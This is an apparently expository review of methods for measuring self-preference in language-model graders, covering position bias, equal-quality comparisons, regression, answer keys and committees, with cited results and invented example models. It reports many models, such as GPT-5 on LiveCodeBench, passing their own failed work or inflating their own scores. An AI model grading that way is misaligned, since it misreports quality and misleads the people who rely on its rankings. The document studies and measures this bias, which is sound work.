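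Position bias complicates the measurement. Swapping the order of the answers reversed 55.4% of verdicts overall and 78.8% of Gemma's. Random error alone can't explain Gemma's rate. If a grader picks a given answer with probability p in either order, its two verdicts disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 50%. A grader that picked the first answer 88% of the time, regardless of content, would reverse about 79% of its verdicts.

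Scoring a reversed pair as 0.5 each cancels the effect of position but also erases any family preference on that pair, so the 6.7 points may understate the preference. The figure is 21.1 points among pairs with consistent verdicts, but this isn't a better estimate because those pairs are a selected group, with more from steady graders such as Qwen than from Gemma.

The choice of panel changed many individual results. A panel in which one grader shared a family with one of the candidates produced a different outcome from a balanced panel of all four families in 18.5% of comparisons. A panel of Gemma alone differed from the balanced panel in 58.3%, largely because of position bias. For scale, neighbours in the top ten of AlpacaEval 2.0, a public model-graded ranking, were a median of 1.09 points apart.

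These models are now old, but newer closed models show similar effects. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for testing graders, measures how much more often a grader prefers a related model's answers than human annotators do, then subtracts the same excess for six control graders. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4 favoured Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 7.6 points and Claude 3 Opus by 6.3. If all the graders judge the same comparisons, the human preference is part of both excesses and cancels out. This leaves a column-wise figure that depends on the control graders being fair to Claude on average.

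Like any measure based on peer consensus, a column-wise figure can't detect a preference that all the graders share.

### Comparing answers of equal quality

Another approach is to compare only answers that are about equally good, so that quality gives the grader little reason to choose either. Yang and colleagues tested 20 models this way on 100 questions:

1. Two models that are not candidates, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, score every answer from 0 to 10, and the researchers average the two scores.
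2. Two answers to the same question count as equal if their averages differ by no more than 0.25.
3. The grader compares its own answer with each equal answer from another model, in both orders. Its own answer counts as chosen only if it wins both times.
4. The grader does the same for pairs of equal answers that other models wrote. One answer in each pair is the target, and the researchers record how often it wins both times.

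The bias is the difference between the two rates:

*self-preference = rate of choosing its own answer − rate of choosing the target answer*

LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74.1% of equal pairs and the target in 43.4%, a bias of +0.307. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own answer in 19.3% and the target in 42.2%, a bias of −0.229.

Before interpreting these numbers, Yang and colleagues checked whether each model could grade. They gave it 100 pairs in which one answer had scored at least 2.5 points higher than the other, and required it to pick the higher-scoring answer at least 80% of the time. Seven of the 20 models failed, and four of these did little better than chance. The table shows the 13 that passed.

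| Grader | Weights | Chose its own answer | Chose the target | Self-preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | Open | 0.741 | 0.434 | +0.307 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Open | 0.566 | 0.341 | +0.226 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Open | 0.568 | 0.416 | +0.152 |
| Qwen3 235B Thinking | Open | 0.476 | 0.352 | +0.124 |
| Grok 3 Mini | Closed | 0.499 | 0.399 | +0.100 |
| Qwen3 235B | Open | 0.504 | 0.415 | +0.090 |
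| Grok 4 Fast | Closed | 0.373 | 0.337 | +0.035 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | Open | 0.395 | 0.371 | +0.024 |
| Kimi Linear 48B | Open | 0.314 | 0.357 | −0.043 |
| Kimi-Dev 72B | Open | 0.125 | 0.242 | −0.117 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Open | 0.119 | 0.271 | −0.151 |
| Hunyuan A13B | Open | 0.236 | 0.388 | −0.152 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Closed | 0.193 | 0.422 | −0.229 |

A new version of a model can behave very differently as a grader. DeepSeek-V3-0324 was nearly neutral, while the later DeepSeek-V3.2 had the second-strongest self-preference in the study.

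Subtracting the target rate corrects for position bias, but not for a general preference, such as one for long answers, that the grader's own answers happen to satisfy. Yang and colleagues argue that it does remove such preferences, but their definition counts each pair of other models' answers twice in the baseline, with each answer as the target once. The target rate is therefore about half the share of pairs on which the grader gives the same verdict in both orders, whatever the reason for that verdict.

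Suppose a grader always picks the longer of two equally good answers and always writes the longest answer itself. It chooses its own answer every time, when the target rate is half the time, so its measured self-preference is +0.5 even though it applies the same standard to every answer. A grader with the same preference that wrote short answers would appear to be biased against itself. In a column-wise comparison, much of this effect would disappear if the other graders also favoured long answers.

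The results also depend on the scores from GPT-5 and Gemini, which determine which answers count as equal. The two models' scores for the same answer differed by 0.54 points on average, more than twice the margin for calling two answers equal. This disagreement does not seem to explain the main results, since varying the margin from 0 to 0.75 kept LongCat's bias between +0.266 and +0.336 and Claude's between −0.228 and −0.196. Three human experts also sorted 1,000 answers, chosen to be hard to tell apart, into groups of equal quality. Their groups matched the automatic labels for 79.8% of pairs.

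Bias in the two scoring models would be harder to detect. If GPT-5 and Gemini overrated Claude's answers, many pairs scored as equal would contain a weaker answer from Claude, which Claude would correctly reject if it judged fairly. Gemma's result needs particular caution because Google develops both Gemma and Gemini. If Gemini overrated Gemma's answers, Gemma's true self-preference would be stronger than the table shows.

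The paper's results for individual types of task are too unreliable to use, so it is better to rely on the overall figures above. One table gives Qwen3 235B Thinking a bias of 0.86 on text generation, while another gives 0.336. For Gemma 3 27B on the same task, the two tables give −0.12 and +0.117.

### A prompt that compares one quality at a time

Yang and colleagues also tested a prompt meant to reduce self-preference. It has the grader choose between the two answers on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity before giving a final verdict. The idea is that a familiar style should have less influence when the grader has to decide a narrow question, such as which answer is more accurate.

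The method reduced bias in all four models tested, each of which had strong self-preference (LongCat-Flash-Chat, DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemma 3 12B and Gemma 3 27B). Bias fell by 31.5% on average, and the graders remained about as good at recognising clearly better answers. Asking a grader to explain its reasoning first did not work as well, and sometimes slightly increased the bias.

Most of the improvement came from LongCat, whose bias fell by 69.9%, from 0.307 to about 0.09. The average improvement was 31.5%, so the other three models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and the two Gemma models, must have improved by only about 10% to 19%, depending on how the paper calculated the average. They would therefore still favour themselves considerably.

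The paper also leaves unclear how the grader reached its verdict. It describes the verdict as a majority vote over the five qualities, but the printed prompt asks for a decision on overall quality and allows only a single letter. The grader never writes down its five choices, so nobody can check the vote. Someone adopting the method could ask for a letter for each quality and count the votes with a script, but would have to test that version separately.

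### Adjusting for independent ratings

If people have rated the same answers, researchers don't need to search for pairs of equally good ones. The regression by Spiliopoulou and colleagues uses human ratings to separate quality from leniency, sensitivity and favouritism. In effect, it fits a line to a grader's scores for unrelated models, which gives the grader's usual score at each level of human-rated quality. Self-preference is how far the grader's scores for its own answers lie above that line.

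Raw scores can hide even a large bias. The grader in the earlier example has a sensitivity of 0.8 and adds a bonus of 0.25 to its own answers. It gives its own answer of quality 0.4 a score of 0.57 and a rival's answer of quality 0.7 a score of 0.56, so the two answers look about equal even though the rival's is much better.

Allowing for sensitivity prevents another mistake. Suppose a third candidate, Elm, also answers the earlier bread question, and the three answers deserve scores of 8, 6 and 4.

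| Alder's behaviour as grader | Alder's answer | Birch's answer | Elm's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| Self-preferring | 9 | 6 | 4 |
| Exaggerates all differences | 9 | 6 | 3 |

In the last two rows, Alder scores itself 3 points above Birch when the difference in quality is only 2. Alder could be favouring itself or exaggerating all differences. Elm's score shows which, because only a grader that exaggerates all differences would also put Birch too far above Elm. A measurement of self-preference therefore needs several unrelated candidates of varying quality.

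Spiliopoulou and colleagues applied the method to nine models and 5,364 answers, each rated by three people on up to six qualities, such as helpfulness and faithfulness to a source text. GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated their own answers. Two older Claude models showed almost no self-preference, and Llama 3 8B underrated its own answers, mainly on faithfulness. GPT and Claude graders also favoured answers from their own model families. These effects were small, but the differences between candidates were small too. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were 0.02 points apart, which is about the size of the bias.

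Human ratings are not an answer key either, because the raters often disagreed. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement averaged 0.28, with 0.47 on helpfulness and completeness but only about 0.15 on conciseness, faithfulness and soundness of reasoning. If a grader's own answers are better in ways that the raters miss, the regression counts the difference as self-preference. This would mainly affect strong models such as GPT-4o. However, the pattern of bias stayed much the same when the researchers replaced the human ratings with those of an unrelated model family.

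Graders that barely distinguish between answers can also distort a regression. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, ten models each selected ingredients for a story from a fixed list, then scored all the selections from 1 to 7. A regression that adjusted for each grader's severity and the quality of the selections showed a self-preference of 0.18 points. But Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3 used two neighbouring values for at least 81% of their scores on every criterion. Without these two graders, the overall effect was 0.003.

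A likely reason is that a grader that gives nearly everything a 6 will overrate weak work, including its own. The adjustment in that study assumed all graders were equally sensitive to quality. The result does not rule out self-preference in ordinary benchmarks, because the models only picked items from a list, so their answers had no writing style to recognise.

### Using strong models as the reference

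When there are no human ratings, a panel of strong models can take their place. *Beyond the Surface* calls the panel's combined verdict a gold judgment, and measures self-preference as follows:

*self-preference = win rate the grader gives itself − win rate the panel gives it*

The panel consisted of GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, none of which was a candidate. In a check on 100 questions, the panel agreed with human annotators on 74% of comparisons. Some of the disagreements cancelled out, so the same model had similar win rates of 66% from the panel and 63% from the annotators.

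The comparison between Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3.1 70B shows why an outside panel is useful. Qwen gave its own answers a win rate of 52.3%, while Llama gave Qwen's answers 50.0%. With only these two graders, both appear to favour themselves, because each gives its own answers a win rate 2.3 points higher than the other does. A column-wise comparison of two graders always produces the same figure for both, so it can't show which one is biased.

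The panel gave Qwen 54.5% and Llama 45.5%. By that standard, Qwen underrated itself by 2.2 points, and Llama, which gave itself 50.0%, overrated itself by 4.5. This comparison reversed the conclusion about Qwen, although differences this small on 500 questions could be partly due to chance.

Differences in win rates are hard to compare because the same bias changes a win rate less when one model is much better than the other. Against Llama 3.1 70B, the reasoning model QwQ 32B had a win rate of 93.0% by its own judgments and 92.4% by the panel's, a difference of 0.6 percentage points. For Qwen2.5 32B, the rates were 62.8% and 60.2%, a difference of 2.6 points. Measured in log-odds, the two biases are similar, at roughly 0.09 and 0.11.

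### Open-source models as graders

These methods give no general reason to expect open-source models to be fairer or less fair graders than closed ones. The range within each group is wider than any consistent difference between them. In the equal-quality study, the ten open-source graders that passed the ability check ranged from strong self-preference to a clear bias against themselves.

Graders from the same model family can show opposite biases in different studies. Awuni and colleagues found that a Qwen grader favoured Qwen models by 7.6 points. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a Qwen grader supported its family's smaller models 2.78 points less than the other graders did, while Gemma and Llama graders supported theirs 3.80 and 2.63 points more, respectively.

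*Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) found self-preference in five of six graders. It was strongest in Gemma 4 26B, an open-source model, and close to zero in Claude Haiku 4.5, a closed one. But the Claude result may be an average of opposite effects. According to the paper, the rubric study by Pombal and colleagues found strong self-preference in the same model on programming answers and the reverse on medical ones.

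| Study | What it measured | Open-source graders | Closed graders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awuni and colleagues | Family preference, in points | +3.4 to +8.4 | Not tested |
| *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* | Family preference, in points | −2.8 to +3.8 | Not tested |
| Spiliopoulou and colleagues | Family preference | None found in Llama or Mistral | Positive in GPT and Claude |
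| Yang and colleagues, able graders only | Self-preference, from −1 to 1 | −0.152 to +0.307 | −0.229 to +0.100 |
| Ansari and colleagues, clinical questions | Self-preference, in places | +0.32 and +0.73 | +0.65 to +2.94 |

The open-source graders' apparent advantage in the last row could hide considerable favouritism, because both are Qwen models whose answers were far behind the rest. On average, the stronger of the two ranked 1.90 places below the next candidate.

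The simulated consultations provide a fairer comparison, because Qwen 3.5 122B ranked first after two turns. At that length, it moved its own transcripts up by 0.62 places. Of the six closed models, the four GPT and Gemini graders were more biased, moving theirs up by 0.77 to 1.05 places, and the two Claude graders were less biased, moving theirs up by no more than 0.10.

### Whether more capable models are fairer

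Small models often appear much more biased than large ones. *Beyond the Surface* reports that Qwen2.5 0.5B overrated its own answers by 41.7 points, while the 14B version did so by only 2.1, and concludes that larger models are fairer graders.

Part of that difference may reflect an inability to judge rather than favouritism. Suppose a panel gives a small model's answers a win rate of 5% against a much stronger rival. If the small model picked winners at random, it would give itself 50%, and its measured self-preference would be 45 percentage points. A random grader that wrote excellent answers would appear biased against itself. The ability check in the equal-quality study is useful because it removes such graders before anyone interprets their bias.

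Among models that can grade, more capable models are not reliably fairer. The 13 graders that passed the check picked the clearly better answer between 81% and 87% of the time, but their biases ranged from −0.229 to +0.307. LongCat-Flash-Chat was both the most accurate and the most biased toward itself. Yang and colleagues also found no clear relationship between the quality of a model's answers and its self-preference.

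The clinical study included two models from each of four developers, one of them labelled as more capable. On the physicians' questions, the more capable model was the more biased one in three of the four pairs:

| More capable model | Bias, in places | Less capable model | Bias, in places |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +2.94 | GPT-5.6 Terra | +2.22 |
| Claude Opus 5 | +0.97 | Claude Sonnet 5 | +0.65 |
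| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.68 | Gemini 3.7 Flash | +1.24 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | +0.73 | Qwen 3.8 27B | +0.32 |

In the consultations, the more capable model was more biased in all four pairs, though the difference was only 0.01 places for the Gemini models and 0.05 for the GPT models. Four pairs are too few to establish that capability increases favouritism, but they do not support the assumption that a developer's best model will be its fairest grader.

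The size of a grader's bias also depends on the task. GPT-5.6 Sol moved its own answers up by 2.94 places on the physicians' questions but by an average of 0.89 in the consultations, with the same seven rivals and scoring criteria. A bias measured on one benchmark is therefore a poor basis for correcting another benchmark's rankings, and anyone who needs a reliable figure should measure it on the answers they intend to rank.

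## Measuring favouritism with an answer key

An answer key, such as a known solution to a maths problem or unit tests for a program, lets a researcher check which answer is right instead of estimating quality. The researcher can then count how often the grader chose the wrong one. This distinguishes a grader that prefers its own answers because they are right from one that prefers them even when they are wrong. The second grader may still be incompetent rather than biased, because a model that got a question wrong may also be unable to see the mistake.

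### When a grader is right to choose itself

Suppose Alder, the invented model from earlier, answers maths questions alongside Birch, a weaker model, and Elm, an equally good one. Alder then compares its own answers with theirs. The table leaves out questions that both models in a comparison got right or both got wrong, because these have no correct choice.

| Rival | Who was right | Questions | Alder chose its own answer |
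|---|---|---|---|
| Birch | Only Alder | 40 | 38 |
| Birch | Only Birch | 10 | 6 |
| Elm | Only Alder | 20 | 19 |
| Elm | Only Elm | 20 | 12 |

Alder's *justified share* is how often it was correct when it chose its own answer. This is 38 out of 44 (86%) against Birch, but only 19 out of 31 (61%) against Elm. Its *harmful rate* is how often it chose its own answer when only the rival's was right. This is 60% against both.

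Alder judges both rivals the same way, but this inflates its win rate much more against Elm than against Birch. By the answer key, Alder should win 80% of these questions against Birch, and it awards itself 88%. Against Elm, it should win 50% and awards itself 78%. The inflation is greater when the models are evenly matched because there are more questions that Alder got wrong and its rival got right.

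### What strong models do when they are wrong

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, measured both rates on real models. Eleven graders from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families compared their own answers with those of seven other models, in both orders and with ties allowed. The questions came from MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems; a 1,000-question sample of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of factual knowledge; and MBPP+, a set of programming tasks with unit tests.

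Models that answered more questions correctly were also better at picking the correct answer when grading, with correlations of 0.71 to 0.90 depending on the task. They also chose their own answers more often, and the answers they chose were usually correct. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5 72B, one of the strongest graders in the study.

| Qwen2.5 72B as grader | MATH500 | MMLU | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|
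| Justified share, average over seven rivals | 97.3% | 84.1% | 85.1% |
| Harmful rate, average over seven rivals | 86.2% | 73.5% | 62.7% |
| Justified share against GPT-4o | 87.2% | 45.0% | 40.0% |
| Harmful rate against GPT-4o | 53.3% | 20.7% | 57.9% |

On MATH500, Qwen was nearly always right when it chose itself, but it also chose itself in most cases where it was wrong. Chen and colleagues found that stronger models generally had higher harmful rates on MATH500 and MMLU, with a weaker trend on MBPP+. Exceptions included Llama 3.3 70B, whose harmful rate on MATH500 was only 34.3%.

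The 86.2% is less certain than it looks. It is an unweighted average over seven rivals, and the rate was exactly 100% against five of them. Qwen made few mistakes on MATH500, so some of these rates probably come from only a few questions.

The results against GPT-4o, the strongest rival, are more relevant to ranking models of similar ability. When Qwen chose its own answer over GPT-4o's on MMLU and MBPP+, it was right less than half the time. This was true on MMLU even though the harmful rate was low, probably because GPT-4o was right more often when the two disagreed. Chen and colleagues conclude that strong models' self-preference is mostly legitimate, but that conclusion depends on comparisons with mainly weaker models.

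### Incompetence can look like favouritism

A model that cannot solve a problem has little basis for comparing two solutions to it. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) collected human judgments of whether models' answers were correct, including answers to business and finance questions. Model graders struggled on the questions they could not answer themselves, even when their overall agreement with people looked high.

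This is a problem for the harmful rate, which is measured only on questions the grader got wrong. A grader might choose its own wrong answer because it favours itself, or because it would have accepted anyone's wrong answer.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, designed a control to tell these apart:

1. Take a question that the grader got wrong and a reference model got right.
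2. Record the probability that the grader votes for its own wrong answer over the reference model's answer.
3. Replace the grader's answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question, and record the probability that the grader votes for that. If several models got the question wrong, average over them.
4. Subtract the second probability from the first, and average the differences over all the questions.

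In the comparison with Elm, Alder chose its own wrong answer on 12 of 20 questions. Suppose it also compares Birch's wrong answers to the same 20 questions with Elm's answers, and chooses Birch's 10 times. Alder's harmful rate is 60%, but 50 percentage points of this reflect a general failure to spot mistakes, and the remaining 10 are self-preference.

Roytburg and colleagues applied the control to 37,448 queries and 16 models, using the methods of four earlier studies, including Chen and colleagues'. For tasks without an answer key, other language models decided which answer was better. The table gives some of the results. The figures before the control are average vote probabilities rather than counts of verdicts, so they are not directly comparable with the harmful rates above.

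| Grader | Task | Before the control | After the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | MATH500 | 30.6% | −5.1 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | MATH500 | 21.4% | −3.8 points |
| Qwen2.5 72B | MATH500 | 54.1% | +20.0 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | MMLU | 65.4% | +23.3 points |
| Qwen2.5 72B | MMLU | 62.0% | +19.3 points |
| Qwen2.5 72B | MBPP+ | 25.8% | +10.3 points |
| GPT-4 | News summaries (CNN) | 49.2% | −17.8 points |

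On MATH500, self-preference disappeared or became negative for seven of the eleven graders. The control also changed which graders looked most biased. On MBPP+, Qwen2.5 72B went from the third-lowest self-preference figure to the highest.

The result for news summaries challenges the 2024 finding by Panickssery and colleagues that GPT-4 favours its own summaries. GPT-4 was less likely to vote for the worse of two summaries when it had written that summary itself than when another model had. However, this test used GPT-5.2's judgement instead of an answer key to decide which summaries were worse.

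On every task, the control matches two answers only by whether each is worse than the reference, so one may be much worse than the other. If the grader's own mistakes are subtler than other models', it will overrate its own answers more even without favouritism. Roytburg and colleagues repeated the test using only answers that made the same mistake as the grader's, and then using only models of similar ability. Both gave consistent results, though with more uncertainty.

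### What the 89.6% figure means

The study's most quoted figure, 89.6%, has two different descriptions. In the abstract of *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg and colleagues write that the confound they found "could reduce measurement error by 89.6%". The paper's lay summary on the website of ICML, a machine-learning conference, instead describes true self-preference as absent in 89.6% of reported instances.

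The figure is an average percentage reduction in measured bias, not a share of instances. The researchers calculated how much the control reduced the bias for each combination of grader and dataset. The unweighted average is 89.6% over 50 combinations, excluding the four for news summaries. According to the abstract, 51% of the original findings were still statistically significant after the control.

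The average reduction also hides large differences between graders, because a result below zero counts as a reduction of more than 100%. Llama 3.2 3B's measured bias on MMLU fell from 18.7 to −12.6 points, a reduction of 167%, which offsets the bias that remained in other graders. On MATH500 the average reduction was 98.8%, yet Qwen2.5 72B's bias was still more than a third of its original figure. The average therefore doesn't justify assuming that only a tenth of a particular grader's measured bias is real.

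### Favouritism on objective criteria

To test rubric grading against an answer key, Pombal and colleagues used twelve models as both graders and candidates. They began with how often a grader passes something that failed:

*overestimation rate = failed criteria that the grader marks as passed ÷ all failed criteria*

They calculated this rate separately for each candidate, then compared the grader's treatment of itself with its treatment of models outside its family:

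*overestimation ratio = rate for the grader's own answers ÷ average rate for unrelated models' answers*

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference, and a ratio of 2 means that the grader is twice as likely to overlook its own failures as those of unrelated models. Dividing by the rate for unrelated models corrects for a grader that is lenient toward all models.

The researchers used two benchmarks with answer keys. IFEval has 541 prompts with instructions that a script can check, such as "no commas". LiveCodeBench tests programming, and the study treated each of 5,685 unit tests for 177 problems as a separate criterion. The study also included HealthBench, the medical benchmark described earlier. It has no answer key for these answers, so the researchers used a majority vote of five graders from different families instead.

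The table gives the ratios for some of the larger models.

| Grader | IFEval | LiveCodeBench | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.47 | 20.15 | 1.54 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 1.30 | 5.97 | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 1.78 | 0.93 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.15 | 1.71 | 0.90 |
| Qwen3 235B | 1.30 | 0.83 | 1.12 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 | 1.34 | 0.71 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.08 | 1.03 | 1.10 |

On IFEval, eleven of the twelve graders had ratios above 1, but Pombal and colleagues could rule out chance for only two. Strong models failed too few instructions to give a precise result. GPT-5 failed only 32 and, when grading itself, wrongly passed seven of them, so its ratio could plausibly be from 0.48 to 2.53. The evidence from LiveCodeBench is much stronger, because most graders' ratios were clearly above 1.

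In an IFEval test limited to open-source models, pairwise comparisons produced considerably more self-preference than rubrics or direct scores. Pombal and colleagues suggest that a model may recognise its own answer more easily when another model's answer appears beside it.

### How GPT-5 can be 97% accurate and still favour itself

GPT-5 was the most accurate grader on LiveCodeBench, with 97% of its verdicts correct, but it also had the highest overestimation ratio. The two results are compatible because accuracy covers every verdict on every candidate, while the ratio covers only failed tests.

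| Author of the programs | Failed tests | Wrongly passed by GPT-5 | Overestimation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 337 | 128 | 38.0% |
| Ten unrelated models | 17,722 | 252 | 1.9% (average per model) |

The ratio of 38.0% to 1.9% is about 20. But twelve candidates with 5,685 tests each give about 68,000 verdicts, so the 128 mistakes are 0.2% of the total and hardly affect GPT-5's accuracy.

These errors matter more to GPT-5's own score. Wrongly passing 128 tests adds 2.3 percentage points to its pass rate, before counting any correct results that it wrongly fails. If GPT-5 had judged its own programs as it judged those of unrelated models, it would have wrongly passed about six tests, adding 0.1 points.

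A grader with a low ratio can still be worse than one with a high ratio. Llama 4 Scout had a ratio of only 1.17, but it wrongly passed 79% of its own failed tests and 68% of other models'. Its errors added 40 percentage points to its own pass rate. GPT-5's ratio is high partly because it made very few mistakes when grading other models' programs.

Difficulty also contributes. Stronger programmers make subtler mistakes, which are harder for any grader to spot. Pombal and colleagues checked this by sorting answers into four groups according to how accurately all twelve graders judged them. GPT-5's ratio ranged from 7.4 to 14.7 in the three hardest groups and fell to zero in the easiest. GPT-oss-120B had an overall ratio of 5.97 but only 1.13 in the hardest group, so difficulty may explain much of its apparent self-preference.

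In another check, the researchers counted only tests that both GPT-5 and one other model had failed. GPT-5's ratio was then 5.5 compared with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 12.3 compared with Qwen3 235B. The uncertainty ranges are wide, but their lower ends are 3.1 and 6.5. GPT-5 therefore still showed self-preference under this check, which is close to the control that Roytburg and colleagues used.

### A few points on HealthBench can reorder peers

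Pombal and colleagues measured how favouritism affects final scores by comparing each grader's HealthBench scores with those from the majority vote, then subtracting the grader's average difference to remove general leniency. GPT-5 gave itself a bonus of 4.6 points out of 100. The largest bonus in the study, 10.9 points, came from Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model.

The bonus didn't affect GPT-5's rank, because GPT-5 was 8.2 points ahead of the next model by majority vote. The models behind it were much closer together:

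| Candidate | HealthBench score by majority vote |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 71.2 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 63.0 |
| Qwen3 235B | 60.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 58.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 57.2 |
| Qwen3 30B | 57.1 |

If Qwen3 30B received the same 4.6-point bonus, it would rise from sixth place to third.

The measured bonus for GPT-5 may be too low, because the majority vote included GPT-oss-120B, another OpenAI model. When Pombal and colleagues removed that vote, GPT-5's overestimation ratio rose from 1.54 to 1.67. The ratio for GPT-oss-120B rose from 1.00 to 1.26, so it had appeared neutral only because its own vote was part of the reference.

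The researchers estimated how much the subject of a criterion increases the odds that a grader will overrate its own answer, beyond any effect on its verdicts about other models. Communication multiplied the odds by about 6.5, with a plausible range of 1.1 to 38. Emergency referrals and global health each roughly doubled them, and complex responses raised them by half. Instruction following had no clear effect.

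Negative criteria were also more vulnerable to favouritism. On these, the grader can favour itself by failing to report a fault, such as excessive length, in its own answer. Pombal and colleagues list this vulnerability first among their practical findings, but negative criteria raised the odds of favouritism by only 8%, much less than several of the subjects did.

### Committees and filtering by agreement

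Replacing one grader with a committee reduced self-preference but did not always remove it. Pombal and colleagues took a majority vote of the largest grader from each of five families, then recalculated the ratio for each member's answers.

| Candidate | LiveCodeBench ratio, graded by itself | LiveCodeBench ratio, graded by the committee |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.15 | 4.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.78 | 1.29 |
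| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.34 | 0.48 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.03 | 0.41 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.83 | 0.95 |

The first four reductions were statistically significant. On IFEval the changes were smaller, and none was significant by itself.

GPT-5 had only one of the five votes, so its favouritism alone is unlikely to explain the remaining ratio of 4.18. More likely, the other graders also missed its subtler mistakes. Pombal and colleagues found evidence of such shared errors in tests that every candidate had failed. The correct verdict on these tests is always "fail", so graders that agree more than chance would predict must be making some of the same mistakes. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.15 on LiveCodeBench and 0.31 on IFEval.

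*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found the same problem on HealthBench. It took 92 errors by a specialised grading model and checked how three language models graded the same items. The language models repeated the error 55.8% of the time, about twice the 27.5% expected if their mistakes were independent. Adding graders therefore helps less than it would if each made its own mistakes.

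Pombal and colleagues attribute the committees' success mainly to including accurate graders, but their analysis does not show this. They analysed the average of the members' individual ratios, not the ratio for the committee's vote. That average was actually higher in committees with more accurate members, probably because accurate graders such as GPT-5 had the highest ratios.

Disagreement within a committee can also show which criteria to distrust. On IFEval, average self-preference fell when the researchers removed criteria on which the graders often disagreed. This method needs no answer key, so it could be useful on open-ended benchmarks. But the criteria that cause disagreement may also be the hardest, and without them a benchmark may no longer distinguish between the best candidates. Graders can also agree on a wrong verdict, as the shared errors show.

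### Mixed evidence on reasoning before the verdict

Chen and colleagues found that graders made fewer harmful choices when they reasoned step by step before giving a verdict. On MATH500, Qwen2.5 14B's harmful rate fell from 59.5% to 27.0%. A related model trained to produce long chains of reasoning had a rate of 24.0%.

When Roytburg and colleagues repeated the test with their control, the benefit of reasoning was inconsistent, and Qwen graders tended to favour themselves more after reasoning. Pombal and colleagues also found no reduction in self-preference when they varied the reasoning effort of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on IFEval. Claude's accuracy rose from 84% at its default setting to 92% with low effort, but its overestimation ratio rose from 0.98 to 1.56.

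These results can all be true because reasoning can help a grader catch more mistakes overall while helping it less with its own. The harmful rate then falls even though the gap between how the grader treats itself and how it treats others grows. The fall in total errors may still be useful to someone using the ranking.

### Why incompetence also distorts a ranking

Incompetence seems to account for more of the apparent self-preference in some models than in others. For the smaller models that Roytburg and colleagues tested, it explains most or all of it. But Qwen2.5 72B kept 31% to 40% of its original self-preference figure on the three tasks with answer keys, and GPT-5 still favoured itself on tests that its rivals had also failed.

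There is also some evidence that authorship itself matters. Pombal and colleagues asked nine open-source graders to identify their own LiveCodeBench answers. The overestimation ratio was 1.88 for answers the graders recognised as their own and 0.72 for those they did not. The two sets of answers may have differed in other ways, so this does not prove that recognition causes the bias.

The accuracy of a ranking depends less on the cause of the error than on its size. Alder and Elm are equally good, so Alder should win 20, or 50%, of the 40 questions on which exactly one of them is right. Suppose Alder had no favouritism and accepted its own wrong answers only as often as it accepts Birch's, which is half the time. It would choose its own answer 19 times when it is right and 10 times when it is wrong, for a win rate of 73%. Favouritism adds two more wins and raises the rate to 78%, so most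 of the distortion comes from Alder's incompetence as a judge.

Alder's grading errors favour Alder rather than cancelling out, because it grades poorly on the same questions it answers wrongly. It credits its own answers on questions it can solve, where they are right, and also on questions it can't solve, where it overlooks their errors. An outside grader of the same ability would also make mistakes, but they would hurt both candidates about equally unless its weaknesses matched one candidate's more closely.

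The harmful rate before the control is therefore the better guide to how wrong a ranking may be, and the figure after the control helps identify what might fix it. Hiding a model's writing style could reduce favouritism that depends on the model recognising its own answers, but it will not help the model solve a problem it got wrong. Using an outside grader that can solve the problem addresses both causes.

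### Whether the results apply to open-ended tasks

Chen and colleagues give two reasons to expect similar behaviour on open-ended tasks. A preference for familiar text comes from a model's training, which is the same whatever the task. Many open-ended answers also contain parts that can be checked, such as the factual claims in a persuasive essay.

The study by Roytburg and colleagues offers some support. Their control reduced measured bias by 98.8% on MATH500, compared with 79% on general instructions, 83% on translation and 68% on questions about truthfulness. More self-preference remained on these three tasks than on maths, but language models supplied the reference verdicts for all three, so errors in those verdicts could account for some of the difference.

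However, as in the clinical study by Ansari and colleagues, the size of the bias depended on the task. The Claude models and Llama 4 Maverick favoured themselves on LiveCodeBench but not on HealthBench. In the study by Pombal and colleagues, the ranking of the twelve graders by ratio on LiveCodeBench had almost no relationship to their ranking on HealthBench (correlation −0.08). *CAREBench* (2026), an open-ended test of child-safety risks, found no strong tendency for its three frontier graders to favour their own families.

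The most direct remedy for a grader's incompetence also works poorly when many answers are acceptable. Krumdick and colleagues recommend giving the grader a correct answer written by a person, so that it does not have to solve the question itself. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) found that this works when only one answer is acceptable. In one test, a grader's accuracy, averaged over correct and incorrect answers, rose from 0.645 to 0.919 when it had the right answer. But when the grader had to find errors in summaries, which can be good in many ways, a reference summary led it to mark correct sentences as wrong.

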